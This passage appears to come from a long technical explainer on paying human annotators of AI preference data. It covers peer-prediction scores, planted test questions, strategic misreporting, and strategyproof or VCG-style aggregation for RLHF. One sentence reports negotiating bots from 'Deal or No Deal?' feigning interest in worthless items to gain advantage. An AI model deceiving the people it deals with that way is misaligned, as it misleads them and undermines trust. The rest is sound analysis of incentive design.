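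Any truthful rule with a limited range of scores can comply if the score sets the chance of winning a lottery. On a scale from −1 to +1, a score of 0.195 becomes about a 60% chance of winning, and a score of 0 becomes 50%. A person can only win or lose, so raising their average score is the same as raising their chance of winning. Miller and colleagues had suggested such a lottery in 2005 for people who dislike risk.

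But a single lottery discards most of the information the labels give about the annotator. Zhang and colleagues measure this loss using a rule's sensitivity, which is how much the expected score responds to effort, divided by how much the score varies by luck. For output agreement on 100 items, one lottery cuts the sensitivity to a tenth of its original level. Holding separate lotteries for small groups of items and averaging the results recovers some of the lost sensitivity, bringing it back to half its original level for correlated agreement.

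Zhang and colleagues' own rule, enforced agreement, avoids lotteries when there are only two possible answers. The collector decides in advance how many of each answer an annotator should give, say 55 "good" and 45 "bad" out of 100. If she reports "good" on all 100, the system changes 45 randomly chosen reports to "bad" before comparing her reports with those of her peer, Dev. They would then match only 50.5% of the time, whereas an honest annotator whose answers already fit the totals would match 70% of the time. Exaggerating the popular answer therefore doesn't raise her pay. They prove that the rule meets the stricter standard for any choice of totals, as long as the two annotators' judgements are positively correlated. The proof fails when there are three or more possible answers.

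They then simulated 50 annotators and 500 items, with five annotators per item and agreement patterns estimated from real labels of chemical compounds. Enforced agreement with a bonus for scores above the 75th percentile got a given level of effort for less money than any truthful rule that paid in proportion to the score, and the saving grew with the effort required. These results depend on the assumed costs and on every simulated annotator choosing whatever effort was best for them. Only trials with real payments can show whether people respond in the same way.

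Tournaments pay by rank, so an annotator can win by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising her own. The guarantee covers only her own score. If the collector uses Clara's labels to score Dev while the two compete for one prize, Clara may gain by disagreeing with him on purpose. Scoring each annotator against people who aren't competing for the same prize would remove this incentive.

### Paying for agreement on rankings

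Annotators usually notice more about an item than they report. Someone may see several strengths and weaknesses in a reply but have to label it either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, point out that the guarantees of earlier rules can fail in this situation.

Suppose annotators rate 90% of replies acceptable. Clara finds one reply barely acceptable and expects 80% of other annotators to accept it. Under the multi-task rules, she can expect to earn 0.80 − 0.90, or −0.10, for reporting "acceptable", because this reply is less popular than average. She can expect to earn 0.20 − 0.10, or +0.10, for reporting "unacceptable", so the rules pay her more to reject a reply she finds acceptable.

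Asking for a ranking avoids this, because it does not depend on where each annotator draws the line. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues (2026) propose, an annotator ranks a set of items, and her score against each peer is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders. If d is the number of pairs in opposite orders, known as the Kendall tau distance, then for M items

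score against one peer = M(M − 1)/2 − 2d

Suppose Clara ranks four replies A, B, C, D and Dev ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so she scores 5 − 1 = 4. With only two replies, she scores +1 if their rankings match and −1 if they don't, which is output agreement.

This simple rule is provably truthful in the stricter sense, so honesty gives annotators the best chance of reaching any cut-off. The collector doesn't need to know people's beliefs. Annotators may also differ in accuracy, which the 2024 rule for comparisons did not allow. The rule extends to coarser reports, such as a top three or a sorting into accept, borderline and reject. If annotators rank different subsets, the collector should score each annotator against one randomly chosen peer, because adding up scores from peers of unequal accuracy can break the stricter guarantee.

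Agreement works here because the theorem assumes that all items look equally promising in advance, and that each annotator is more likely to see any two items in their true order than in the reverse order, whatever the other items look like. An annotator who prefers A to B can then infer that a peer probably does too. The Bradley–Terry model and several other standard models satisfy these assumptions. Clara's case doesn't fit them, because she prefers A but believes that most people prefer B. These assumptions are much more plausible for two answers to a physics question than for two paintings.

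Annotators can also get the maximum score without being honest if they all rank the replies in the order they appear on the screen. Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest shuffling and rephrasing the replies separately for each annotator, so they have no common labels or positions to follow. Honesty then pays the most of the remaining strategies, tied only with everyone reversing their whole ranking.

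In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings had a better chance than random ones of reaching any given level of pay, as the theorem predicts. On the sushi data, real rankings usually did better than random ones, but not at every level. The researchers also took one person's real ranking and swapped neighbouring items at random, up to 45 times, and the average pay for that ranking fell as the number of swaps increased. This is evidence that the score tracks how well a report reflects an annotator's taste when others largely share that taste. It is weak evidence for people whose tastes are unlike their peers', because no score based on agreement can distinguish an unusual ranking from a careless one.

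### Different beliefs and different tastes

Most of these proofs assume that annotators share a common prior, meaning they hold the same beliefs about what is likely before each sees the item. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) call this assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, because people's different experiences make it unrealistic. They apply peer prediction to language models, scoring an answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. They also prove that in a large and varied pool, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by lying, even without a common prior.

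The theorem can call for a very large pool. Suppose a question has four possible answers, people's probabilities for an answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and seeing one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor. To guarantee with 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1 points, the theorem's formula calls for about 1,470 participants and the same number of forecasters. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, so smaller pools may also work well, but the proof gives no useful guarantee when there are only three labels per item.

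Differences in taste are harder to deal with than differences in belief. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three phones A, C, B and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. Clara is in the minority and knows the split. Under the bonus–penalty rule, on average she loses 0.8 points if she truthfully reports that she prefers B to A and gains 0.8 if she lies. The ranking rule also rewards her for lying. Chen and colleagues (2024) give a similar example of early adopters, who want the latest technology, and late adopters, who want stable, cheap phones. They consider their assumption reasonable for the quality of chatbot replies but doubtful for political opinions.

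Scoring annotators only against others who share their tastes would help if the collector could tell which annotators have similar tastes. But annotators would have a reason to manipulate any labels used to group them, since they may prefer to join the group whose answers are easiest to predict.

### Signals that everyone can copy

The rules that cancel chance agreement stop people from profiting by giving the same answer to every item, but they don't stop people from basing their answers on the same easy-to-spot feature. If that feature varies from item to item, the resulting labels match on the same item and differ across items, just as honest labels do. Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the problem of cheap signals and admit that their rule would not work as well when it arises. Their example is reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of by quality. Similarly,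 annotators who compare chatbot replies could pick the longer one, and shuffling or rephrasing the replies might not hide which one is longer.

A chatbot's opinion is a particularly convenient signal. Suppose Clara and Dev stop reading and paste each reply into the same chatbot, which rates 55% of replies good and gives both of them the same verdict. They then agree on every shared reply but still on only 50.5% of unrelated ones, so each earns 0.495 per reply. That is about two and a half times what they earned by reading honestly, and it takes almost no effort.

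They don't even have to arrange it. If Dev's honest rating matches the chatbot's verdict 75% of the time and Clara's own rating 70% of the time, she earns 0.245 by copying the chatbot and 0.195 by reading. Honesty then isn't an equilibrium. This will happen more often as chatbots get better at predicting what a typical annotator would say, unless the collector can adjust the scores for chatbot use.

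Rules for comparisons have the same gap. If all annotators copy their preferences from one chatbot with a consistent ranking, their labels are perfectly transitive. Each annotator then earns 0.67 points on average under the bonus–penalty rule, assuming the third item is equally likely to rank first, second or last. Honest annotators earn less because their judgements contain some noise. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each annotator sees only her own judgement and chooses her report independently of the others.

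Chen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that equilibria in which annotators use different strategies might pay more than honesty, but they expect such collusion to be rare because it requires complex coordination. That expectation is less plausible when annotators share an office or a group chat, where one message is enough to spread a simple rule such as "choose the longer reply".

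## Pay tied to planted test questions

Annotators who all choose the longer reply can earn well under peer prediction, because it compares them only with one another. A collector could catch them with a planted test question, such as a pair in which the longer reply is plainly wrong. When the real questions are matters of taste, the collector first has to find or make pairs that almost everyone would judge the same way.

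### Making a pair with a known answer

The simplest way to make a test question is to make one of the two items deliberately bad, as *GameLabel-10K* did by using images generated from another prompt. A collector of chatbot comparisons could show a reply to a different question. Software can produce any number of these pairs.

The collector can also search the real pairs for easy ones to use as test questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be nearly certain, because if careful readers split evenly on a pair, an annotator's answer doesn't show how carefully they read it. The pair should also look like the rest, because annotators who can spot the test questions may take care over those and rush the others.

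The proposed search for test questions uses a reward model trained on earlier comparisons. The collector keeps the pairs for which the model's predicted probability that one item is preferred is furthest from 50%. On most of six preference datasets, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. Human experts can then remove doubtful pairs, since some recorded answers may be wrong. If one planted pair in ten had the wrong recorded answer, an annotator who judged every pair correctly would still score only about 90%.

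The two criteria also conflict when most real pairs are close calls, because a pair with an obvious answer then stands out.

An experiment tested the second criterion on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each annotator chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were planted, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the annotators saw planted pairs that looked like the others, while the rest saw the same pairs with an explicit instruction to pick a particular reply.

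With disguised pairs, annotators who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs, and those who didn't scored 81.1%. With explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was about four points wider with disguised pairs, so they separated careful from careless annotators a little better. But that difference could easily be chance, because only 45 people saw each version and one mistake in seven lowers an annotator's score by 14 points. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment could measure accuracy but didn't test taste.

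### Setting the pass mark

With two planted pairs, an annotator who guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right. More planted pairs reduce that chance, but the collector also has to avoid failing honest annotators who make mistakes.

Suppose a batch contains ten planted pairs and the pass mark is eight. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, 56 have at least eight right, so a guesser passes 5.5% of the time. An honest annotator who gets each pair right with probability 83% fails about 23% of the time. Other choices give these errors:

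| Planted pairs | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Honest annotator (83% accurate) fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17.2% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 52.7% |
| 20 | 14 | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 35 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Doubling the number of pairs while keeping the pass mark at 80% stops nearly all the guessers but does not help the honest annotator pass, because her true accuracy is so close to 80%. Lowering the mark to 70% makes her much less likely to fail. With 50 pairs and that mark, the chance that a guesser passes and the chance that she fails are both below 1%.

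No pass mark can reveal whether someone who scored 83% misjudged some of the pairs or guessed on a third of them.

Because removal is permanent, wrongful dismissals add up over repeated tests. If the collector tests everyone on ten pairs each week and dismisses anyone who scores below eight, about two thirds of the honest annotators in this example will be gone after four weeks. Pooling each person's answers over five weeks would give the much safer 50-pair test, but it would also let a guesser work for five weeks.

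Planted pairs cost as much to label as real ones and yield no new preferences. They made up two ninths of the pairs in the Prolific experiment and about three eighths of the labels in *GameLabel-10K*. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using between a few tens and a hundred planted pairs. At 30 cents each, 50 of them cost $15 per annotator. If one pair in ten is planted, an annotator has to label 500 pairs to produce 50 test results.

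### How much care a bonus buys

The table treats accuracy as fixed, but annotators can adjust their effort to the pass mark. In the principal–agent model of Liu and colleagues, the annotator chooses η, the share of pairs she reads carefully. The company sees only which of n checks she passed, and her pay can depend on nothing else. The two sides gain

annotator: G(pay) − E(η)

company: μ(η) − pay

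where G is the value of money to the annotator, E is her effort, and μ is the value of careful labels to the company. The model assumes that she dislikes risk, and that extra care never gets easier as she becomes more careful.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 comparisons carries a $100 bonus for getting 80% of the planted pairs right, and reading a pair carefully takes effort that the annotator values at 6 cents. For simplicity, suppose she doesn't mind risk and is always right when she reads. If she reads 60% of the pairs and guesses the rest, she gets 80% right on average, so she needs to read somewhat more than 60% to be fairly sure of the bonus.

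She does best by reading 85% of the batch when it contains ten planted pairs, 78% when it contains 50, and only 71% when it contains 200. She reads less as planted pairs are added because she needs less protection against bad luck. To prevent this, the company has to raise the pass mark as it adds them.

Even with the best pass mark, the company does worse than it would if it could see η and pay for it directly. A risk-averse annotator wants extra pay because they might work carefully and still lose the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus. If pay instead rises in proportion to the number of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, and no contract can make it shrink faster.

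Cutting the shortfall to a tenth requires raising the number of checks from 100 to about 1,000 under proportional pay, and to about 5,400 under a bonus. These figures describe rates of improvement, so they don't show which contract is better when the number of checks is small. Under a bonus, the annotator can also fine-tune her effort to the pass mark. If she could choose only from a few fixed levels of care, the shortfall would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, as earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous choice more realistic, which seems right because an annotator can always skim a little more.

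A bonus does give the company more control than proportional pay over how much care the annotator takes, because the company can set a minimum standard.

### Double or nothing

Proportional pay is generous to guessers. If each correct answer to a planted two-choice question earns an equal share of 80 cents, guessing everything earns 40 cents on average. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, proposed a rule that pays guessers far less and lets annotators skip questions they are unsure about. The collector picks a confidence level T, above which annotators should answer and below which they should skip. With G planted questions,

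pay = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × m₁ × m₂ × … × m_G

where each multiplier m is 1/T for a correct answer, 1 for a skipped question and 0 for a wrong answer.

With a confidence threshold T of 1/2, three planted questions and pay between 0 and 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer to a planted question doubles it, and a single wrong one reduces it to zero. Annotators don't know which questions are planted. If an annotator thinks her answer has probability p of being correct, giving it multiplies her expected pay by p/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged, so she should answer only if p is greater than T.

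When choosing between two items, a worker is always at least 50% sure of their better guess, so T has to be above 1/2 to give anyone a reason to skip. With T = 3/4, the reward starts at about 34 cents and rises by a third with each correct answer. A worker who guesses on all three questions earns 10 cents on average, while one who skips all three earns about 34 cents for no work. Under proportional pay with the same threshold, skipping everything would earn 60 cents.

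Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that gets annotators to answer and skip in this way and also satisfies a condition they call "no free lunch". Under this condition, an annotator gets the minimum payment if every answer she gave to a planted question is wrong.

The proof starts with an annotator who is exactly T sure. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = (pay if she skips)

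Suppose the minimum pay is zero and the worker has got one question wrong and skipped the rest. The no-free-lunch condition makes her pay zero. If she instead answers one of the skipped questions, the equation requires the average of her pay if right and her pay if wrong to be zero too. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this step for the other questions shows that one mistake always reduces her pay to zero. It then follows from the equation that each correct answer must multiply her pay by 1/T if she has made no mistakes.

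The rule also heavily penalizes honest mistakes. An annotator who answers every question with 95% accuracy has a 14% chance of losing the whole reward with three planted questions, and a 40% chance with ten. In preliminary experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with more than 900 worker–task pairs, Shah and Zhou found that the rule often cut error rates by half or more without raising the total cost. Some of that improvement presumably came from people skipping the hard questions.

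Skipping is less useful for preference questions. Shah and Zhou designed the rule for questions with exactly one correct answer, where skipping avoids a probable error. A person's judgment that two replies are equally good is worth recording, because a dataset without such pairs would make people's preferences look stronger than they are.

### Checking annotators against an expert or themselves

Collectors can avoid planted answers by having an expert label a sample of the same pairs. Suppose a careful annotator would prefer the first reply with probability p, and the expert would with probability q. In the model of Liu and colleagues, an annotator who reads a share η of pairs and guesses the rest agrees with the expert with probability

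1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If p and q are both 70%, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a guesser 50%. Telling them apart takes roughly 400 checks, with about a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three real preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 samples per annotator. The test would need far fewer on a fourth dataset, in which most preferences were clear.

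Someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week would thus need a few hundred of them checked. The company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then have to check the experts. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes a hierarchy in which a supervisor checks a few workers, who check the layer below. If each checker checks ten people, three layers cover 1,110 workers while the supervisor checks only ten. This solves the problem of scale, but each layer judges the next by its own taste.

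Liu and colleagues prefer to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether they give the same answer. If a careful annotator contradicts herself with probability e, the two answers match with probability

1/2 + η(1/2 − e)

With e at 5%, a careful annotator matches herself 95% of the time and a guesser 50%, so about ten repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them. This works even if few people share her taste, whereas expert checks can put her at a serious disadvantage. If she would choose the first reply 10% of the time and the expert would choose it 80% of the time, careful reading produces agreement on only 26% of such pairs, and she would do better by guessing.

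The comparison depends on e, for which Liu and colleagues tried several assumed values. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who are attentive but inconsistent, which suggests that e may not be small. If e were 25%, the check would take about 40 repeats, which is still a tenth of the number of expert checks in the example.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer reply will choose the same reply both times, as will someone who copies a chatbot that chooses consistently. Swapping the two replies on the second showing catches people who always click on the left, since they will contradict themselves every time. Annotators may also remember the pair, so the repeats need to be far apart.

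### Spotting the planted pairs

Annotators can often identify the planted pairs by comparing notes. Suppose the collector has 50 planted pairs, shows each annotator ten at random, and sends every real pair to only one person. Two annotators then have a 92% chance of seeing at least one pair in common, and any such pair must be a test.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini describe a system they built to flag planted questions by exploiting their limited number. Workers share information through a browser plug-in and a server. The system still worked against various kinds of randomisation, and even against planted questions generated by software. When the researchers tested it with data from a popular crowdsourcing platform, workers spent longer on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose,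 but people under pressure to earn more per hour may behave differently.

Collectors can respond by replacing planted pairs often and by sending real pairs to several annotators too, so that repetition no longer reveals which pairs are planted. They can also mark test questions openly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) tried this on tasks such as outlining objects in images, where workers can put in more or less effort. Testing people both at the start and at regular intervals maintained quality significantly better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further.

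Open tests suit tasks with a standard that workers can learn. In preference labelling, feedback on an off-topic reply does no harm, but feedback on two replies of similar quality would teach annotators to report the collector's preferences instead of their own.

Annotators don't even need to compare notes if they can spot the planted pairs at a glance, as they usually could in *GameLabel-10K*. They can then click at random on the rest without losing pay, so the close pairs, where the collector most needs people's judgement, get random labels. Harder planted pairs would make this strategy less effective, but honest people disagree on those pairs.

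### Unusual but honest answers

Suppose four-fifths of annotators match the collector's answer on each of ten planted pairs 95% of the time, while the other fifth honestly disagree with the collector on two of the pairs. They might, for example, find a joke harmless that the collector considers offensive. If passing takes eight matching answers, an annotator in the majority fails about 1% of the time and one in the minority fails 31% of the time, because a single mistake on the other eight pairs will usually fail her.

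If the collector dismisses everyone who fails, the minority's share of the workforce drops from 20% to 15% after one such test and to 6% after four. The remaining workers will agree with each other more, which the collector could easily mistake for better labels.

Choosing only pairs with nearly certain answers is meant to prevent this. But if a reward model chooses the pairs, its confidence will be highest where its training labels agreed, and those labels may come from a workforce that was already missing the minority. Experts with varied backgrounds could look for planted pairs that their communities would answer differently. The collector could also combine a low pass mark on planted pairs with repeated pairs, so that nobody loses work over a few unusual answers that they give consistently.

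These precautions protect honest annotators but don't stop others from answering dishonestly. AI respondents can also pass attention checks. An annotator who wants the model to favour her party can answer all the obvious pairs correctly, collect the full bonus, and still misreport her preference wherever the two replies are close.

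## Annotators who misreport in order to steer the model

An annotator who cares what the trained model does can earn every bonus for careful work and still misreport his preferences. How much he gains by misreporting depends on how the developer combines his reports with everyone else's.

Suppose three annotators each state how a chatbot should handle medical questions, on a scale from 0 (always send the user to a doctor) to 1 (always answer directly). Farah's ideal setting is 0.2, Gus's is 0.4 and Hugo's is 0.9. The developer uses the average of their reports, which is 0.50 if all three are honest. Hugo wants a higher setting, so he reports 1.0, and the average rises to 0.53.

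The others can misreport too. If all three know one another's ideals, Farah reports 0, Hugo reports 1, and Gus reports 0.2 because that brings the average to 0.4. None of them can then do better by changing only their own report. The average is a reasonable compromise, but all three recorded numbers are false, which matters if the developer also wants to know how far people disagree.

Now suppose the developer takes the median, the middle report. Honest reports give 0.4. Hugo's exaggeration changes nothing, because any report above 0.4 leaves Gus in the middle, and a report below 0.4 would move the setting further from what Hugo wants. The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning that nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. The drawback is that the median ignores how far Hugo is from the others, so an ideal of 0.5 would have counted just as much as 0.9. Strategyproofness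 requires that each person submit only one report. If Hugo opens two more accounts and reports 0.9 from each, the median becomes 0.9.

### How pooled comparisons act as a vote

Developers usually train on pooled comparisons, not on settings that annotators choose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons produces rewards that rank replies in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

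This happens because the best-fitting rewards must predict the right number of wins for each reply. If every pair comes up equally often, as the theorem assumes, a reply that wins more often overall needs a higher reward. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any reply any score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores depend on who is honest:

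| Reply | Everyone honest | A's supporters claim that C beats B | B's supporters claim it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 70% |

With honest labels, B gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count. A's supporters can make A win if just over a third of them claim that C is better than B. But B's supporters prefer C to A, so they have a reason to make the same claim. C then wins, although every annotator thinks it is worse than B.

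A collector could catch this lie with a planted test question, because everyone honestly prefers B to C. The lie is harder to catch when honest people disagree about the two replies. If there were only two possible replies, nobody would have a reason to lie, because only a truthful report helps the reply they prefer.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% gain 50 points. Including it would help users by 9.2 points on average, but replies that include it lose 80% of their comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method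 can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. A student who badly needs the information can't show how badly by answering honestly, so she has a reason to rank the strongest rivals to her preferred reply below worse replies.

The comparison with voting is imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give a vast range of replies and changes as developers collect more data. An annotator therefore can't predict exactly how lying about one pair of replies will change the model. But if he only wants more replies of a certain kind, he may not need to, because he can favour that kind whenever it appears.

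### What one strategic annotator can cost

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models annotators who care about what the trained system does. Each reply has measurable features, such as how funny or informative it is. An annotator's reward from a reply is the sum of these features, each multiplied by the weight he gives it. The developer gives each annotator a fixed set of pairs of replies to label and wants to train the model that gives annotators the highest average reward.

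An honest annotator labels the pairs according to his real weights, with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula implies. A strategic annotator chooses false weights and labels every pair as if those weights were his own. He can exaggerate a preference by labelling more consistently than his real weights imply. For example, if he chooses the funnier reply 90% of the time instead of 73%, his preference for humour looks more than twice as strong.

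In one of their examples, the developer must choose between two options. One annotator, Ivo, cares only about humour, and the other, Jia, only about information, each with a weight of 1. Option A scores 0.5 on both features, while option B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for information. If both annotators are honest, A is worth 1.0 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer chooses A. But suppose Ivo pretends to dislike information, with a weight of −1. A then appears to be worth 0 to him, its total drops to 0.5, and the developer chooses B. Ivo's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Jia's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help whichever annotator is worst off.

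One strategic annotator can do far more damage. Suppose ten annotators care mildly about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, while an eleventh wants the chatbot to mention his favourite football team. Option A scores 0.99 for accuracy. Option B scores 0.01 for mentioning the team and 1.00 for rhyming, which nobody cares about. The eleventh annotator claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1. B then appears to be worth 1.00 and A 0.99, so the developer chooses B, and the real total reward falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The negotiating bots in *Deal or No Deal?* used a similar trick when they feigned interest in worthless items.

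Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that one strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. This worst case is possible only because the liar can claim a preference as strong as those of all the others combined. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall strength, the ten honest annotators would easily outvote him. Rescaling would not stop Ivo, however, because B would still beat A by 0.53 to 0.50.

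### The price of a strategyproof rule

A developer could use a rule that nobody can manipulate, but it may perform very badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such rule achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, however much data the developer collects.

Their proof treats each reply as a candidate in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance is to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total of 9.9, but letting one annotator decide gives about 1, even if that annotator is chosen at random. When annotators mostly agree, nearly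 any of them would decide well, so the loss in practice may be much smaller than the theorem allows.

The median avoided this problem in Hugo's case because the possible settings lay on a line and everyone preferred settings closer to their own ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features by assuming that the developer can adjust each one independently, for example by making replies funnier without making them less informative. The developer in Ivo's example couldn't do this. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

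1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from that person's own comparisons.
2. Work out the range of weights that would be plausible given those comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model that gives the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, the best model would maximise each feature whose median weight was positive and minimise each feature whose median weight was negative. Only the sign of each person's weight matters, so the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If Ivo likes humour, exaggerating how much he likes it doesn't change his vote, and pretending to dislike it can only hurt him.

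But the developer has to estimate the weights, and an error can change the sign of a median close to zero. This leaves a small incentive to lie. With high probability, an annotator's gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor κ is larger when the annotator's pairs provide little information about some of the models that the developer might end up with. The annotator can't change κ, because the developer chooses the pairs. Four times as many comparisons per person halve the possible gain.

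The guarantee on the resulting model's quality includes two errors, one that shrinks as 1/√k and one that grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of pairs each one labels. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must label four times as many pairs to keep the second error from growing, so the total number of labels increases eightfold.

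The first part assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more annotators join. That is reasonable when tastes are spread symmetrically, but not when they are lopsided. If 70% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it +5, the average is +0.8, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. So a median would also fail the students who need to know about the Pell Grant.

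To use this algorithm, the developer needs to know who supplied each label and needs enough labels from each person, but doesn't need to know anyone's true preferences. Most players in *GameLabel-10K* supplied fewer than 50 labels, which would leave a wide range of plausible weights.

### Charging people for their influence

Payments can discourage misreporting without discarding how much people care. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, named after three economists who worked on auctions and public decisions, each participant pays for the loss that their participation causes to everyone else. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt the rule to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. The charge is

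charge to a group = (best total for the others without it) − (total for the others with it)

Suppose Ivo's and Jia's rewards are in dollars. Without Ivo, the developer would choose A, which is worth $0.50 to Jia. If Ivo is honest, the developer still chooses A, so Ivo pays nothing and gains $0.50. If he lies, the developer chooses B, which is worth nothing to Jia, so Ivo pays $0.50 for an option worth $0.75 to him, and his net gain falls to $0.25.

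Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is each group's best choice under this rule, whatever the others report, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. For example, a group that sees some value in every reply, but more in some than others, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite. The payments also discourage groups from overstating how many people they represent.

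The researchers tested the rule on the language model Llama-2 7B, with one group that valued harmless replies and another that valued humour, and repeated the test with summaries of Reddit posts. When they exaggerated one group's size or preferences, the chosen model became more valuable to that group, but the charge rose by more than the gain. Exaggeration can therefore benefit a group when there is no charge, but the tests don't show whether real groups would exaggerate, because the researchers supplied all the reports.

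Calculating the exact charge for each group requires training another model without that group's data, so ten groups could mean up to ten extra training runs. The company could save money by using intermediate versions of the model from the main run instead, but then honesty would no longer be guaranteed to be each group's best strategy. It could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative charges.

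The company needs each group's full reward model, expressed in money, but it doesn't need to verify the reports. This arrangement is better suited to customers who share the cost of a model than to annotators, who expect to earn money and would lose some of their pay if their labels changed the outcome. Measuring preferences in money also gives more influence to people who can pay more.

### Weights that follow accuracy

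Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the reward. Each annotator reports the probability that one reply is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average of the reports. After releasing the updated model, the developer learns which reply customers actually preferred and adjusts each annotator's weight:

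new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how harshly the rule treats mistakes. Suppose an annotator believes that a reply has a 70% chance of being preferred. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.21, while exaggerating to 1.0 raises it to 0.30. For five annotators and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If she faced similar questions throughout, honesty would leave her with about three times as much weight as exaggeration.

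Hao and Duan assume that annotators want as much weight as possible. They conclude that even the median isn't truthful, because annotators would change their reports to have a better chance of being the one in the middle. Hugo had no reason to do that, since he cared about the chatbot's setting, not whose report determined it. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that annotators care what the model does, which they consider more realistic.

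The rule also shares a weakness with output agreement. An annotator with unusual tastes keeps more weight if she predicts what most customers will choose than if she reports her own preferences.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the same formula to questions of fact, such as whether a road is congested. Road sensors can check the answers after a delay. If this check is wrong with probability at most ε, an annotator's best report differs from her true belief by no more than ε. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, have no such check. Without one, a developer might estimate accuracy from the labels themselves, but annotators could then gain weight by siding with the majority.

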